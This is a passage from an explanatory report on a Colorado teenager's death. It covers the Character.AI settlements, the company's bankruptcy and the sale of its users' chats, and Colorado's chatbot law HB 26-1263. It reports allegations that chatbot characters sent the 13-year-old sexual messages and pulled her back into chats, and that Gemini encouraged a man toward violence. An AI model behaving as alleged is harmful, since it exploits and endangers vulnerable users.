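Juliana's parents settled with Character.AI, its founders and Google less than four months after suing them. The terms are confidential, and it is not public whether the family has received any money. In October 2026 Character.AI's maker filed for bankruptcy, and by early December it had chosen a buyer for the app.

### The January 2026 settlements

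News of the settlement came first from Texas, where the two sides asked a federal court on January 6, 2026, to pause their case. They had reached a deal that would probably resolve the similar suits too, according to Mealey's *Parties Seek Stay After Possible Settlement Of AI Chatbot Suit* (2026). By the next day, the parties had also told courts in Florida, Colorado and New York. The Florida filing, quoted in the newspaper Dawn, described a "mediated settlement in principle to resolve all claims between them." In mediation, a neutral person helps the two sides negotiate but cannot impose a result. "In principle" meant that they had yet to finish and sign the agreements.

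The deal covered the Garcia suit and four others and included the two founders, ABC17 News reported. An Associated Press story in Newsday said the filings gave no terms and judges still had to approve the agreements. Fortune found no admission of liability in them.

Social media companies facing similar accusations had chosen to go to trial. Miller (2026), in *Character AI, Google avoid risks by settling US case over chatbot safety*, pointed out that their trial was only weeks away when the chatbot suits settled. Character.AI and Google had good reason to avoid a trial because, after the Garcia ruling, they faced demands for internal documents and a possible decision that chatbot output is not protected speech. Such a decision would have hurt them in every later case.

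Nearly a week after the deal became public, Character.AI and the Social Media Victims Law Center issued a joint statement, quoted by Calvert. They said the company had taken "innovative and decisive steps with regard to AI safety and teens" and would push the rest of the industry to follow. Four months earlier, the law firm had accused the company's founders of knowingly marketing a predatory technology to children. The praise is for changes the company made after Juliana died, so it is compatible with that accusation. But the two sides probably negotiated the wording along with the settlement, so the statement is poor evidence of what the lawyers thought of the app.

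Montoya has not softened her criticism of the chatbots, whose behavior she described to NPR in September 2026 as "extreme sexual abuse." She can evidently still talk about her daughter's chats, whatever else the agreement requires her to keep secret.

### Whether the Colorado suit is over

Judge Conway dismissed the Garcia suit on January 7 because the parties had settled. The Colorado cases took longer. On July 31, 2026, the parties in those cases told the judges they had signed settlement agreements but were "awaiting necessary judicial approvals of a minor settlement," according to MLex's *Character Tech, Google settle Colorado suits over AI chatbots, parties tell court* (2026).

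MLex's summary doesn't identify the minor, who was probably T.S., the other Colorado plaintiff. Courts generally review a settlement made for a living child because children cannot give up legal claims on their own. Juliana's parents are adults who sued over her death, so their agreement may not have needed the same review.

This also explains why news reports disagree about the family's lawsuit. After Colorado's chatbot law was signed in May 2026, CBS News reported that Montoya was suing the company, while NPR wrote in September that her family had settled in January. The parties had agreed to settle by January, but the suit was probably still open in late May, because the judges had not yet heard that anyone had signed. NPR's description is more useful, because nobody was preparing for a trial after January.

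News coverage does not mention a dismissal of the Montoya suit. The judge may have closed the case since July, or it may still be open with no disputes left to resolve. The bankruptcy could also have delayed the final paperwork.

### What the settlement establishes

The settlement shows that the defendants preferred a deal to continuing the case, and that the parents accepted one. It does not show that the app was defective or caused Juliana's death. Companies settle weak claims to save money and strong ones to avoid a verdict, and without knowing the amount, it is hard to guess which applies here. Even a large payment would be ambiguous, because a company might pay a lot to avoid one unfavorable ruling that could affect millions of users.

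The settlement also has little legal value for other families. A settlement sets no precedent, and Federal Rule of Evidence 408 generally bars anyone from using one to prove that the disputed claim was valid. The next family to sue over a chatbot could cite Conway's order, but nothing from the Colorado case. The parents had also asked the court to order changes to the app and limits on how the company used children's data. The settlement may include promises of that kind, but outsiders have not seen its terms, so they cannot check whether the company has kept them.

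### Why Character.AI went bankrupt

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it deals with its debts under a court's supervision. Character Technologies used it to find buyers rather than to reorganize and carry on.

Character.AI blamed its bankruptcy on high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" in a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reported that the company had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs for its failure.

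The families' lawsuits don't fully explain Character.AI's bankruptcy, since the company had also lost users. It claimed about 20 million when it announced the under-18 ban in October 2025. A year later, a Justice Department filing put the number at 12 million a month (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). The company had expected the ban to affect only about a tenth of its users, so the ban alone doesn't explain the fall unless many more users were under 18 than it had thought.

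### What the bankruptcy means for the families

A bankruptcy filing pauses most lawsuits against the company and most attempts to collect money from it. This "automatic stay" prevents the first creditor to sue from taking everything. It does not normally protect other defendants, so a family could still pursue Google or the founders. One founder, Noam Shazeer, now works at OpenAI, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

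The law then sets the order in which the company's money goes out:

1. Lenders with collateral come first, up to the value of that collateral.
2. The costs of the bankruptcy follow, including lawyers' and bankers' fees, and then certain protected debts such as some wages and taxes.
3. Ordinary unsecured creditors share what is left in proportion to what the company owes them.
4. Shareholders get anything that remains.

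A family with an unpaid settlement would normally be in the third group, alongside suppliers and people with pending lawsuits. The family's claim would be much easier to prove than a pending lawsuit, because the family would need to show only that the company had signed an agreement and not paid. Someone with a pending wrongful death claim would still have to prove the whole case, and federal law sends that trial to a district court, not the bankruptcy court.

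It is not public whether the Montoya settlement was paid before October 12, or who was supposed to pay it. Google also signed the Colorado agreements. If Google or an insurer covered the family's share, the bankruptcy may not have affected them. If Character.AI owed the money and had not paid, Juliana's parents could receive only part of what it promised.

Even a payment already received might have to be returned. A bankrupt company can sometimes recover what it paid creditors in the 90 days before filing, in this case since July 14. The parties reported the signed agreements on July 31, so a payment by Character.AI that summer could fall within the period. Creditors have several defenses, though, and there is no public sign that the company has tried to recover money from any family.

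### The sale of the app

Character.AI sold its assets in two packages. Disney offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive license to some of the company's technology and for certain legal claims the company held. Brinsa reports in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that, according to the company, the deal gives Disney no access to user data.

The other package was the app, with its brand, AI models and user accounts. The first bidder Character.AI named was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which offered $10 million. Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the company was formed in Delaware on November 13, one day before Character.AI picked it. The contract named no parent company or investors. Character.AI later disclosed that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was behind Smirks and Pangs, which the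 judge then approved as lead bidder.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction in December but had to pay far more than its first offer. Its final bid was worth over $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of this was cash. Disney won its license at the original $20 million. Immersive Holdings will get the app if the sale to Smirks and Pangs fails.

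The two deals would bring in about $44.7 million in cash, less than the company's reported debts even before lawyers' and bankers' fees. The company may have other money, and the non-cash part of the bid may cover some debts, but unsecured creditors have reason to worry they won't be paid in full. Investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023.

The company asked to sell everything "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances" (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). Under such a sale, people with claims against Character.AI would seek payment from the sale money, not from the new owner. A family whose child was harmed in 2023 could not ordinarily sue Smirks and Pangs over that harm, even though the app would keep its name, characters and models.

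Judge Brendan Shannon still has to approve both sales. He has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8, 2026, and the company expects to complete the sales around December 31.

### What will happen to users' chats

The chats are the most disputed part of the sale. Attorneys general from 42 jurisdictions objected to the sale, saying it included chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of which belonged to minors. Constantin reports that the sale would also include users' IP addresses and the risk scores Character.AI assigned to users it had flagged. Some of the chats are about self-harm and suicidal thoughts, as Juliana's were.

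The states pointed to a line in the company's privacy policy: "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." The company argued that the policy allowed the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the policy "ambiguous." It also quoted a chatbot on the app that had promised a user not to share anything without permission, Smalley reports. That promise probably doesn't bind the company, so it was a poor basis for deciding what to confide.

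The first Smirks and Pangs deal depended on a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without asking users again, according to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026). In October the states had listed nine conditions for any buyer of the platform and its data. None of them appeared in the standard contract the company drew up for bidders, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026).

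The states did get an independent reviewer, a consumer privacy ombudsman who advises the judge on how a sale would affect users' privacy but does not make the decision. At a hearing on October 30, the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one. By the end of November the court had ordered the appointment, according to a statement by North Carolina's attorney general covered in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

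Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, wanted the court to go further and pause the sale of both the chats and the AI models. He argued that the company might have built the models on data it had no right to collect or use. This is a serious concern because a child's conversations are hard to remove from a model that has learned from them. But a bankrupt company loses users and money while it waits, which would leave less for its creditors. Any family still owed a settlement is in an unpleasant position, because a buyer may pay more for an app that comes with its users' conversations, and that money could help pay the settlement.

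On December 2, Character.AI said it was not selling the data to a data buyer and that users would keep their accounts and chat histories under the new owner. It also said that no accounts or data of users under 18 would move to Smirks and Pangs.

That exclusion is a real concession, but it relies on the company knowing who is under 18. Until late 2025 the company mostly took users' word for their age, so some children's chats may still be filed under adult accounts. The announcement also doesn't address chats that users wrote as children if they have since turned 18.

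Juliana would still be under 18 today. Her account should be excluded from the sale if she gave her real birth date, but the new owner might receive her conversations with Hero if she claimed to be an adult. Her family has its own copy of the conversations from her phone.

### The cases that continue

Kentucky sued Character.AI on January 8, 2026, the day after the families' settlements became public. It was the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The families could not settle on the state's behalf, and the bankruptcy does not necessarily stop the state's suit. The automatic stay has an exception for governments enforcing laws that protect the public, though a state that wins money must still wait with the other creditors to collect it.

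The sale could be a bigger problem for Kentucky than the stay, because an order to make the app safer would achieve little against a company that no longer owns it. In October, Kentucky and other states told the bankruptcy court that any sale must address the "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues," as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). If the judge doesn't make this a condition of the sale, the states may have to start again with the new owner.

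Most of the other litigation concerns larger companies. NPR counted at least 75 lawsuits in federal and state courts by September 2026 that accuse AI developers of harm caused by their chatbots, many of them involving children. This count does not measure how often chatbots hurt people. Law firms now advertise for such clients, as Calvert notes, so more of the people who believe a chatbot harmed them are likely to sue.

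The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven of the suits against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2025. Another firm, Edelson, represents Adam Raine's parents. In its answer to the Raine suit, OpenAI disputes what caused Adam's death and points to his earlier problems. Character.AI could have made the same argument about Juliana's anxiety and her trouble with friends. Her case never resolved that question, and a California ruling on the argument would be the closest available answer.

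In March 2026 the family of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man who died by suicide, sued Google over his relationship with its own chatbot, Gemini. The family alleges that Gemini also encouraged him to commit mass violence. Google responded that "unfortunately AI models are not perfect" and that Gemini had referred him to a crisis hotline. Google cannot argue, as it could about Character.AI's chatbots, that it did not design Gemini.

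## The dispute over Colorado's chatbot bill

Colorado passed its first law on chatbots and children in May 2026, over the objections of Juliana's mother, Cynthia Montoya. Montoya wanted the state to regulate chatbots, but she testified twice against the bill, House Bill 26-1263, and then asked the governor to veto it. The sponsors said the bill would give children some protection while legislators worked on more. Montoya said it would protect technology companies, and other opponents accused Google, which her family had sued, of writing it.

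The bill required chatbot operators to tell users they were talking to AI and to have a plan for responding to users who mention suicide. It also set extra rules for chatbots' interactions with children, including rules on sexual content and emotional dependence.

### Juliana's place in the debate

In March 2026, before the bill's first hearing, The Denver Gazette's *As parents claim some AI chatbots encourage teen suicide* included Juliana and her mother. The newspaper later removed them because, according to an editor's note, Montoya had clarified that she was "in strong opposition" to HB 1263. The note doesn't include the original description of her, but readers of a story about protecting children from chatbots could easily have assumed that a bereaved mother supported the bill. The corrected story opens with Megan Garcia and her son, who lived in Florida, and mentions no Colorado family.

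Representative Sean Camacho, a Denver Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, told The Colorado Sun (2026) in February that he had brought the bill after an outcry from constituents. He said some had told him that chatbots "sexually groomed" their children, who went on to harm themselves. This closely resembles what Montoya says happened to Juliana. Nobody had yet registered to lobby against the bill.

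Other people's accounts of Juliana's death became simpler as the debate went on. Denver7's *Colorado parents and advocates say the AI chatbot bill doesn't do enough* called Montoya the only Colorado parent of a child who died by suicide "because of a chatbot," although no court had found that a chatbot caused Juliana's death. In slowtechrevolution's *When “Child Safety” Protects Big Tech Instead*, a parent who testified alongside Montoya wrote that a chatbot had encouraged Juliana to take her own life, but none of Hero's published messages does so. Montoya objected to the bill's wording, and her objections don't depend on how these accounts describe her daughter's death.

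### The sponsors' case

Camacho sponsored the bill with Representative Javier Mabrey, another Denver Democrat, and Senators Iman Jodeh, a Democrat from Aurora, and John Carson, a Republican from Highlands Ranch. According to Colorado Newsline, Camacho told the House committee that chatbots "operate under no legal duty to consider the well-being of the user" and that Colorado law did not address this.

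Juliana's parents would not have fully agreed. Their lawsuit relied on existing negligence and product liability law, as the Garcia suit had done with some success. But a family can use those laws only after a child has been hurt, and a settlement like theirs sets no rule for anyone else. A statute could set requirements for every operator in advance.

The first version would have required operators to take "reasonable measures" to prevent several kinds of harm. Camacho called this a well-known legal standard and compared it to landlords' duty to keep homes habitable and companies' duty to protect private data. Courts are used to deciding what is reasonable, and a flexible standard can become stricter as technology improves. Jodeh later defended the wording to CBS News, saying the technology could change between the bill's passage and the next session in January.

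The sponsors also had to consider Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat and wealthy technology investor who preferred federal rules on AI to state ones. Mabrey suggested that a stronger bill could face a veto. In 2025, Polis had vetoed a bill that would have made social media companies remove accounts that sexually exploited minors or sold guns or drugs. He cited concerns about privacy and innovation, according to *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado* (Wilson, 2026).

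It is unclear, though, how much the sponsors could have added to the bill without Polis objecting. Camacho told the Gazette in March that he believed his narrowly written bill had the administration's full support. If he was right, they might have been able to add something.

Broader wording could also have run into trouble in court. Hawaii was considering a similar bill, which, like Colorado's, restricted statements that "simulate emotional dependence." Hawaii's attorney general warned that the phrase was undefined and might violate the First Amendment, and recommended deleting it. The warning is in the testimony file headed *Testimony of the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs* (2026). The Colorado sponsors don't appear to have made this argument in public, but it is a decent reason not to ban every kind of manipulative conversation in one bill.

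### Who supported the bill

Healthier Colorado, a health advocacy organization, was the main group behind HB 1263 and helped shape it. Its policy manager, Alexis Alltop, said that legislators had waited ten years to regulate social media and should not do the same with chatbots, according to The Denver Gazette's *Bipartisan Colorado bill targeting AI chatbot risks advances*. The Colorado PTA, the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative and the Colorado Coalition Against Sexual Assault also testified in favor. The coalition cited ParentsTogether Action's test of Character.AI as evidence that children needed protection now.

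Some supporters had other concerns. The policy coordinator of the Colorado Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics (2026) wrote that chatbots kept calling themselves her "dietitian colleague" even after she corrected them, and that the bill would stop them from posing as licensed professionals. Verna Rolland, a school leader, supported the bill but asked senators to strengthen its protections against emotional reliance. She enclosed statements from fourth and fifth graders, one of whom thought AI should send anyone in distress to a person for help.

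Jai Jaisimha, a cofounder of the Transparency Coalition, also testified for the bill in March. Days earlier, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* had quoted him criticizing parts of a group of similar state bills that included HB 1263. He called the language on when a company must treat a user as a child a "technical loophole." He evidently thought a bill with such flaws was still worth passing, a judgment Montoya rejected.

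### Montoya's case against the bill

"No bill is better than this bill," Montoya told the House committee. She said she would be the first to support it if she thought it would help at all. She worried most that parents would believe the bill protected their children when it did not, which she called "quite simply dangerous."

False reassurance would have made little difference to Juliana's parents, who had never heard of Character.AI, but it is more dangerous for parents who know about an app and are deciding whether to allow it. Nina's mother, in the New York suit, had believed the app was safe for children as young as 12. A parent like her might worry even less if she heard that Colorado now regulated chatbots.

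Sierra Kindig, a labor and delivery nurse at Denver Health, answered this argument in written testimony to a Senate committee. She had attended a town hall on chatbots held by Blue Rising, a nonprofit that campaigns for children's online safety, and was surprised when the group opposed the bill. She wrote that she would still be cautious about AI if the bill passed, and that children would get protections "now, not a decade too late." But since she had attended the town hall and submitted testimony, she was probably much better informed than most parents. Neither side offered evidence of how ordinary parents respond to a law like this one.

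Blue Rising objected to the standard itself. Antonia Merzon, its senior policy advisor, argued that "reasonable measures" let operators decide for themselves what to do, and so wrote the status quo into law. This overstates the problem a little. A company makes the first decision under any flexible standard, but a court can later find its measures unreasonable. Merzon's point is stronger before anyone goes to court, when a company could do very little and still say it was complying.

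The parent who writes slowtechrevolution also argued from experience that legislators promise to strengthen a weak law later, then decline because they have just passed one. She had spent six months talking to dozens of lawmakers, so she may well be right about how they behave. Her argument is also a reply to the sponsors' best point. If passing a weak law now makes a strong one less likely next year, passing it has a drawback even if it does some good in the meantime.

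Other opponents included the National Parents Union, Mothers Against Media Addiction and Lori Schott, whose daughter Annalee died by suicide in 2020 after a social media addiction. Laura Marquez-Garrett, the lawyer who had connected Juliana's notebooks with Sewell Setzer's, testified against the bill in the Senate.

### How the bill passed

The House committee met on March 26, according to the hearing record, Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For HB26-1263* (2026). Montoya was on the first panel of witnesses. The Gazette's March story had given March 12 as the date of the first hearing, and Transformer later reported that a hearing set for March 19 had been postponed. The votes below are from the bill's official history, Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026).

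| Date in 2026 | Vote | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 26 | House Business Affairs and Labor Committee | 10 | 3 |
| April 21 | Full House | 40 | 24 |
| May 5 | Senate Business, Labor, and Technology Committee | 5 | 0 |
| May 11 | Full Senate | 24 | 11 |
| May 12 | House, to accept the Senate's changes | 48 | 16 |
| May 12 | House, final passage | 42 | 22 |

At the March hearing, the committee replaced "minor users" with "minor account holders." Opponents said this would leave out children who used an adult's account or lied about their age. The enacted law largely addressed their objection by covering other users as well as account holders when the operator knows they are minors.

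They had less success with the standard of care. During the House floor debate on April 20, Representative Brandi Bradley, a Littleton Republican, complained that under undefined standards one company might do a lot and another "the bare minimum and still claim compliance." Mabrey replied that a coming amendment would replace the phrase "reasonable measures," according to The Center Square's *Colorado House advances bill restricting AI chatbots*. Camacho's amendment, *HB1263_L.008*, replaced the word "reasonable" with "technically feasible" in one of the bill's provisions.

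The sponsors presented this as a tougher standard. Healthier Colorado argued in *Colorado General Assembly Sends Conversational AI Safety Bill to Governor’s Desk* (2026) that "technically feasible" depends only on whether a system is capable of something, whatever it costs the company. On that reading, an operator could no longer refuse a safeguard because it was too expensive, as it might have under "reasonable."

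Montoya and the other families thought the new phrase was as bad as the old one. Schott later said that "two words" had given the industry a "get-out-of-jail card," because a company could skip a safety measure by claiming it was not feasible. Healthier Colorado has the better reading of the words, since whether something is technically possible is a question of fact that a company cannot settle by saying so. The families' fear is still reasonable in practice, because the company knows far more than anyone else about what its own model can do.

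House members also rejected two amendments aimed at conduct like that alleged in the Montoya suit. Bradley's (2026) *HB1263_L.011* would have banned "grooming behavior," defined as a pattern of building a child's trust to increase dependence, for example by mirroring the child's emotions, encouraging secrecy or discouraging real-world relationships. Juliana's parents had alleged nearly all of this. Richardson's *HB1263_L.015* would have barred chatbots from encouraging a child to withhold information from a parent, guardian or trusted adult.

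Mabrey said he was willing to keep discussing the grooming language as the bill moved to the Senate. Parts of Bradley's definition would have been hard to apply, since a chatbot that responds sympathetically to a sad child is arguably mirroring the child's emotions. It is harder to see why the House rejected Richardson's amendment, which was a single clear rule. When a chatbot tells a 13-year-old to keep something from her parents, she gets no benefit that the state would need to protect.

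The Senate received the bill on May 4 and held its only committee hearing the next day, where Montoya testified again. The hearing record, also titled Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For HB26-1263* (2026), lists at least ten witnesses against the bill and eight in favor. All five senators on the committee voted for it anyway. According to the slowtechrevolution writer, one senator told the writer and Montoya that she was deeply sorry and that this was the best the committee could do.

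### The amendment made in Juliana's name

Senator Kyle Mullica, a Thornton Democrat who represents the district where Montoya lives, cited Juliana's death when he proposed strengthening the bill's rules on sexual content, according to the Miami Herald's *Colorado Senate approves bill regulating AI chatbots* (2026), a reprint of a Denver Post story. The original bill required companies to try to prevent such content. Mullica wanted chatbots to shut down any conversation that turned sexual, even if the chatbot had started it. Montoya says Juliana did not begin any of the sexual conversations on Character.AI, so a rule that covered only a child's own requests would not have addressed the problem she described.

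Senators adopted the amendment, but Montoya did not change her mind. The night before the final Senate vote, she said in a statement that the bill still had "widely gaping loopholes" that companies would use to keep abusing children. She said companies that could not stop their products from exploiting children should "keep them off the shelves."

Mullica said he was sorry she felt that way. He said he had also voted for a failed amendment to fix the "technically feasible" language, and did not want that to be the end of the effort to stop sexual exploitation by chatbots. His position is easy to defend, because he had tried to meet both of her objections, succeeded with one, and then had to vote on the bill in front of him. But the result was awkward, since the Senate changed the bill in response to Juliana's death and then passed it against her mother's wishes.

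### The families' appeal to the governor

Montoya asked Polis to veto the bill. "HB 1263 is not protection for kids. It's protection for platforms," she said, as quoted in The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI's Mass Shooter Problem, Colorado Passes Big Tech's Chatbot Bill*. She added that she was not optimistic. In May, she and several other parents from around the country with similar stories sent Polis a letter explaining why they opposed the bill.

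The bill reached Polis on May 28, and he signed it the next day. Montoya told CBS News that closing the loopholes the bill had put into law would take several years. Jodeh said that children would at least have protection for the coming year and that legislators could return to strengthen the law.

Both women wanted a new bill in 2027, so that effort will soon test the disputed claim that a weak law delays a strong one. In October 2026, Montoya, Schott and other parents working with Blue Rising called for changes at an event with Attorney General Phil Weiser, then the Democratic candidate to succeed Polis. Montoya asked legislators to work with people who had "lived in this unbelievable pain."

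### Whether Google helped write the bill

Several opponents said the industry had written the bill. Dawn Reinfeld of Blue Rising told Denver7 that legislators had let some of the biggest technology companies "write a bill that's meant to regulate themselves." The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, said parents and advocates had accused Google lobbyists of writing the bill, but it published no documents to support the accusation. Montoya said the industry had "undoubtedly" made the law behind the scenes.

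Google had an interest in the bill as the maker of Gemini and as a defendant in the Montoya suit, which was probably still open when Montoya testified against HB 1263.

The sponsors were open about talking to technology companies. Camacho told the Sun in February that they had worked with companies to find rules the companies could reasonably implement. In October, Healthier Colorado's communications director, Mary Kate Morr, listed technology companies, mental health providers and teen advocates among the groups consulted, but did not mention bereaved parents. Schott said the parents had been left "standing in the hallway," and the slowtechrevolution writer says the drafters never included Montoya in their discussions.

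Healthier Colorado denied that the industry had written the bill. Google did not respond when the Sun asked about it, and neither Google nor the sponsors answered Transformer's questions about Google's role. The strongest published support for the charge is NPR's September 2026 investigation of Google's part in state chatbot laws. According to Wilson's summary, NPR found that Google "played a role in shaping" the Colorado bill, which is a weaker claim than saying Google wrote it.

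In March, Transformer had found that bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho closely resembled a new Oregon law but contained similar concessions to the industry. Most exempted chatbots built into another service. They also limited lawsuits by victims and restricted when a company had to apply the rules for children. Transformer concluded that the shared wording suggested some coordination. Google had publicly backed the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, but Transformer did not report that it had done so in Colorado.

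The similarity also has an innocent explanation. States often borrow from one another, and Camacho said he had used parts of other states' laws. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, told Transformer that he had not seen a model bill. But he said Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when it worked with legislators on individual provisions. Such lobbying could produce similar bills in six states even if Google never supplied a full draft.

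Google representative Nahelani Parsons testified in support of the Hawaii bill on February 10, nine days before Colorado's bill was introduced, but asked for changes. Google wanted to remove a provision that it said would let individuals sue. It also wanted the rules to apply only to people with accounts, and to exclude AI features inside other products, such as Google Maps and Google Docs.

Colorado's law only partly matches this list. The March change to "minor account holders" was close to what Google had asked for in Hawaii, but legislators undid it before the bill passed. Google's request about built-in features was more successful. In May, the Senate committee adopted the Colorado General Assembly's *HB1263_L.019*, which exempts some features inside other software. The exemption would probably cover Google's own examples, Maps and Docs, but it excludes features designed to simulate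 companionship or encourage emotional dependence, as well as features of social media platforms.

This is roughly what one would expect if Google lobbied on the bill and other people also influenced it. It does not rule out that Google supplied some of the original text. The committee records don't help much, since neither lists Google or any other technology company as a witness. The slowtechrevolution writer describes a senator questioning a "tech lobbyist" at the Senate hearing, but nobody on the official witness list clearly fits. She also says she saw Google lobbyists talking with Republican senators outside the room afterwards, which would show that they were following the bill.

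The Colorado Chamber of Commerce, the state's main business group, took the position "amend" on HB 1263, according to its *Policy Council Positions 2026* (2026), but opposed another bill that session to protect young people on social media. Its position fits the families' suspicion that companies could accept HB 1263, though Camacho had said in February that he wanted a bill they could accept.

Transformer's other five bills had mixed results. Arizona's governor vetoed that state's bill (Arizona State Senate, *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2311*), while Hawaii's governor signed his state's version on July 14 (Green, 2026). By September, twelve states had laws on companion chatbots, including Colorado, Georgia, Idaho and Nebraska (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*).

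Drafts of the Colorado bill and the sponsors' correspondence with Google would show who proposed which wording. Morr said in October that Healthier Colorado had "pushed for even more than was ultimately signed," so someone must have resisted, but she did not say whether that was the companies, the governor's office or other legislators.

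## What the Colorado law requires and whether it would have helped Juliana

If Colorado's chatbot law had been in force in autumn 2023, Character.AI would have had to refer Juliana to a crisis service when she wrote about suicide. It would also have had to try to stop its characters from sending her sexual messages. It would not have had to tell her parents anything. The law might well have spared her some of the worst conversations, but it is much less certain that it would have saved her life.

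HB 1263 formally took effect in August 2026, and its duties begin on January 1, 2027, more than three years after Juliana died.

### Which services the law covers

The law applies to operators of "conversational artificial intelligence services," which the Colorado General Assembly's summary of the enacted law defines as AI systems that are open to the public and mainly simulate human conversation. Character.AI clearly fits this definition. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2026) defined an operator as anyone who develops such a service and makes it public, or who offers one to a consumer.

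Most of the exemptions are for tools that few people would treat as a companion. As amended by the House on April 20, Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026) exempts, among other things, chatbots for shopping and customer service, software for businesses and developers, some health care services, and theme park attractions that discuss only the park. A chatbot inside a video game is exempt if it talks only about the game. Character.AI could not have used that exemption because Hero, though a character from a video game, talked to Juliana about her friends and schoolwork in an app that was not a game.

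The Senate committee loosened some of these exemptions. The House had exempted voice assistants only if they could not "maintain" dialogue about suicide, and the committee changed that word to "encourage." A voice assistant that discusses suicide with a child might now be exempt as long as it cannot encourage such dialogue. The committee also restored a narrower version of an exemption for features inside other software, which the House had removed from the introduced bill. The full Senate passed four more amendments on May 8, so the signed act may differ in some details.

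Google would probably not have counted as an operator of Character.AI. It supplied computing power but did not offer the app to consumers, and under the House version an app store is not an operator just because it provides access to a chatbot. The law also does not regulate app store ratings, so Juliana could still have downloaded an app rated 12+ without asking anyone.

### How the wording changed

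The bill became stricter in most respects between February and May, though Montoya opposed it throughout. The first column below comes from the introduced bill, also titled *House Bill 26-1263* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026).

| Issue | Introduced bill | House version, April 20 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children covered | Users the operator knows, or is reasonably certain, are minors | Account holders and users the operator knows, or is reasonably certain, are minors | Account holders and users the operator knows are minors |
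| Estimating age | Not required | Required | Required |
| Sexual content | Reasonable measures | Technically feasible measures | Technically feasible measures, plus a protocol for ending some conversations |
| Simulated emotional dependence | Reasonable measures | Reasonable measures | Technically feasible measures |
| Suicidal messages | "Reasonable efforts" to refer the user to a crisis service | Referral required, with further steps in repeated or severe cases | Protocol that refers the user to a crisis service |

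The House committee's change from "minor users" to "minor account holders" in March weakened the bill, but it did not last. The House changed the standard to "technically feasible" only for sexual content, and the Senate then extended that standard to emotional dependence.

### Whether the company would have known she was 13

Most protections for children apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor. The introduced bill did not require operators to find out, but the enacted law requires them to estimate users' ages with "commercially reasonable" or generally accepted methods.

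Published accounts don't give the birth date that Juliana entered. If it was her real one, the company knew she was 13, and all the protections for minors would have applied from her first day on the app. If she claimed to be an adult, the company would have had to do more to determine her age. In 2023 it could have argued that asking for a birth date was the generally accepted method, since many other apps did no more. That argument will be weaker in 2027, because Character.AI itself has since used a system that estimates age from behavior. A girl's messages about classes and trouble with friends would give such a system a lot of evidence about her age.

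The word "knows" may also create a loophole, which would give some support to Montoya's complaint. Earlier versions covered users whom the operator was reasonably certain were minors, but the legislature's summary of the enacted law omits that phrase. If the act also omits it, a company whose software rates a user as probably 14 could say that it suspected her age but did not know it.

Senate Bill 26-051, a separate law from the same session, could close much of this gap. It makes operating system providers ask for a user's age or birth date when someone sets up an account on a device (Vivek, 2026, *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*). The operating system then gives apps an age range, which they must use to comply with other laws unless they have reliable evidence that it is wrong. If Juliana's phone had held her real birth date, Character.AI would have learned that she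 was a minor even if she had lied to the app.

### AI disclosures and engagement rewards

Operators must tell all users that they are talking to AI. The House version requires operators to do this at the start of each day's first conversation and at least every three hours after that, or to keep a notice on the screen. The chatbot must also say it is AI when a user asks. The bill as introduced required the general notice only where a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human.

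Character.AI could have complied easily by expanding the small notice it already displayed. The disclosure would probably not have helped Juliana much, since none of the published messages suggests that she thought Hero was human.

The law also bans rewards that encourage minors to keep chatting. Healthier Colorado's *Governor Polis Signs Bill to Protect Users from Harms of Conversational AI* (2026) gives points, streaks and badges as examples. The House version covered only points and similar rewards that the operator gives at unpredictable intervals with the intent to increase use.

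Juliana's parents complained that the bots messaged her when she stopped replying, and an operator could reasonably argue that a message is not a reward in the way that points are. Montoya is right that this duty misses the problem she described. It covers a technique from games and social media, but a companion chatbot can hold a child's attention by telling her that it misses her.

### Sexual conversations

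The limits on sexual content would probably have helped Juliana most. The House version told operators to take technically feasible measures to keep a chatbot from doing any of the following with a minor:

- describing or depicting sexually explicit conduct
- saying that the minor should engage in it
- taking part in erotic or sexually explicit interactions

This rule covers both text and images that the chatbot produces, no matter who started the conversation. If Montoya's account is accurate, several characters did what the rule is meant to prevent.

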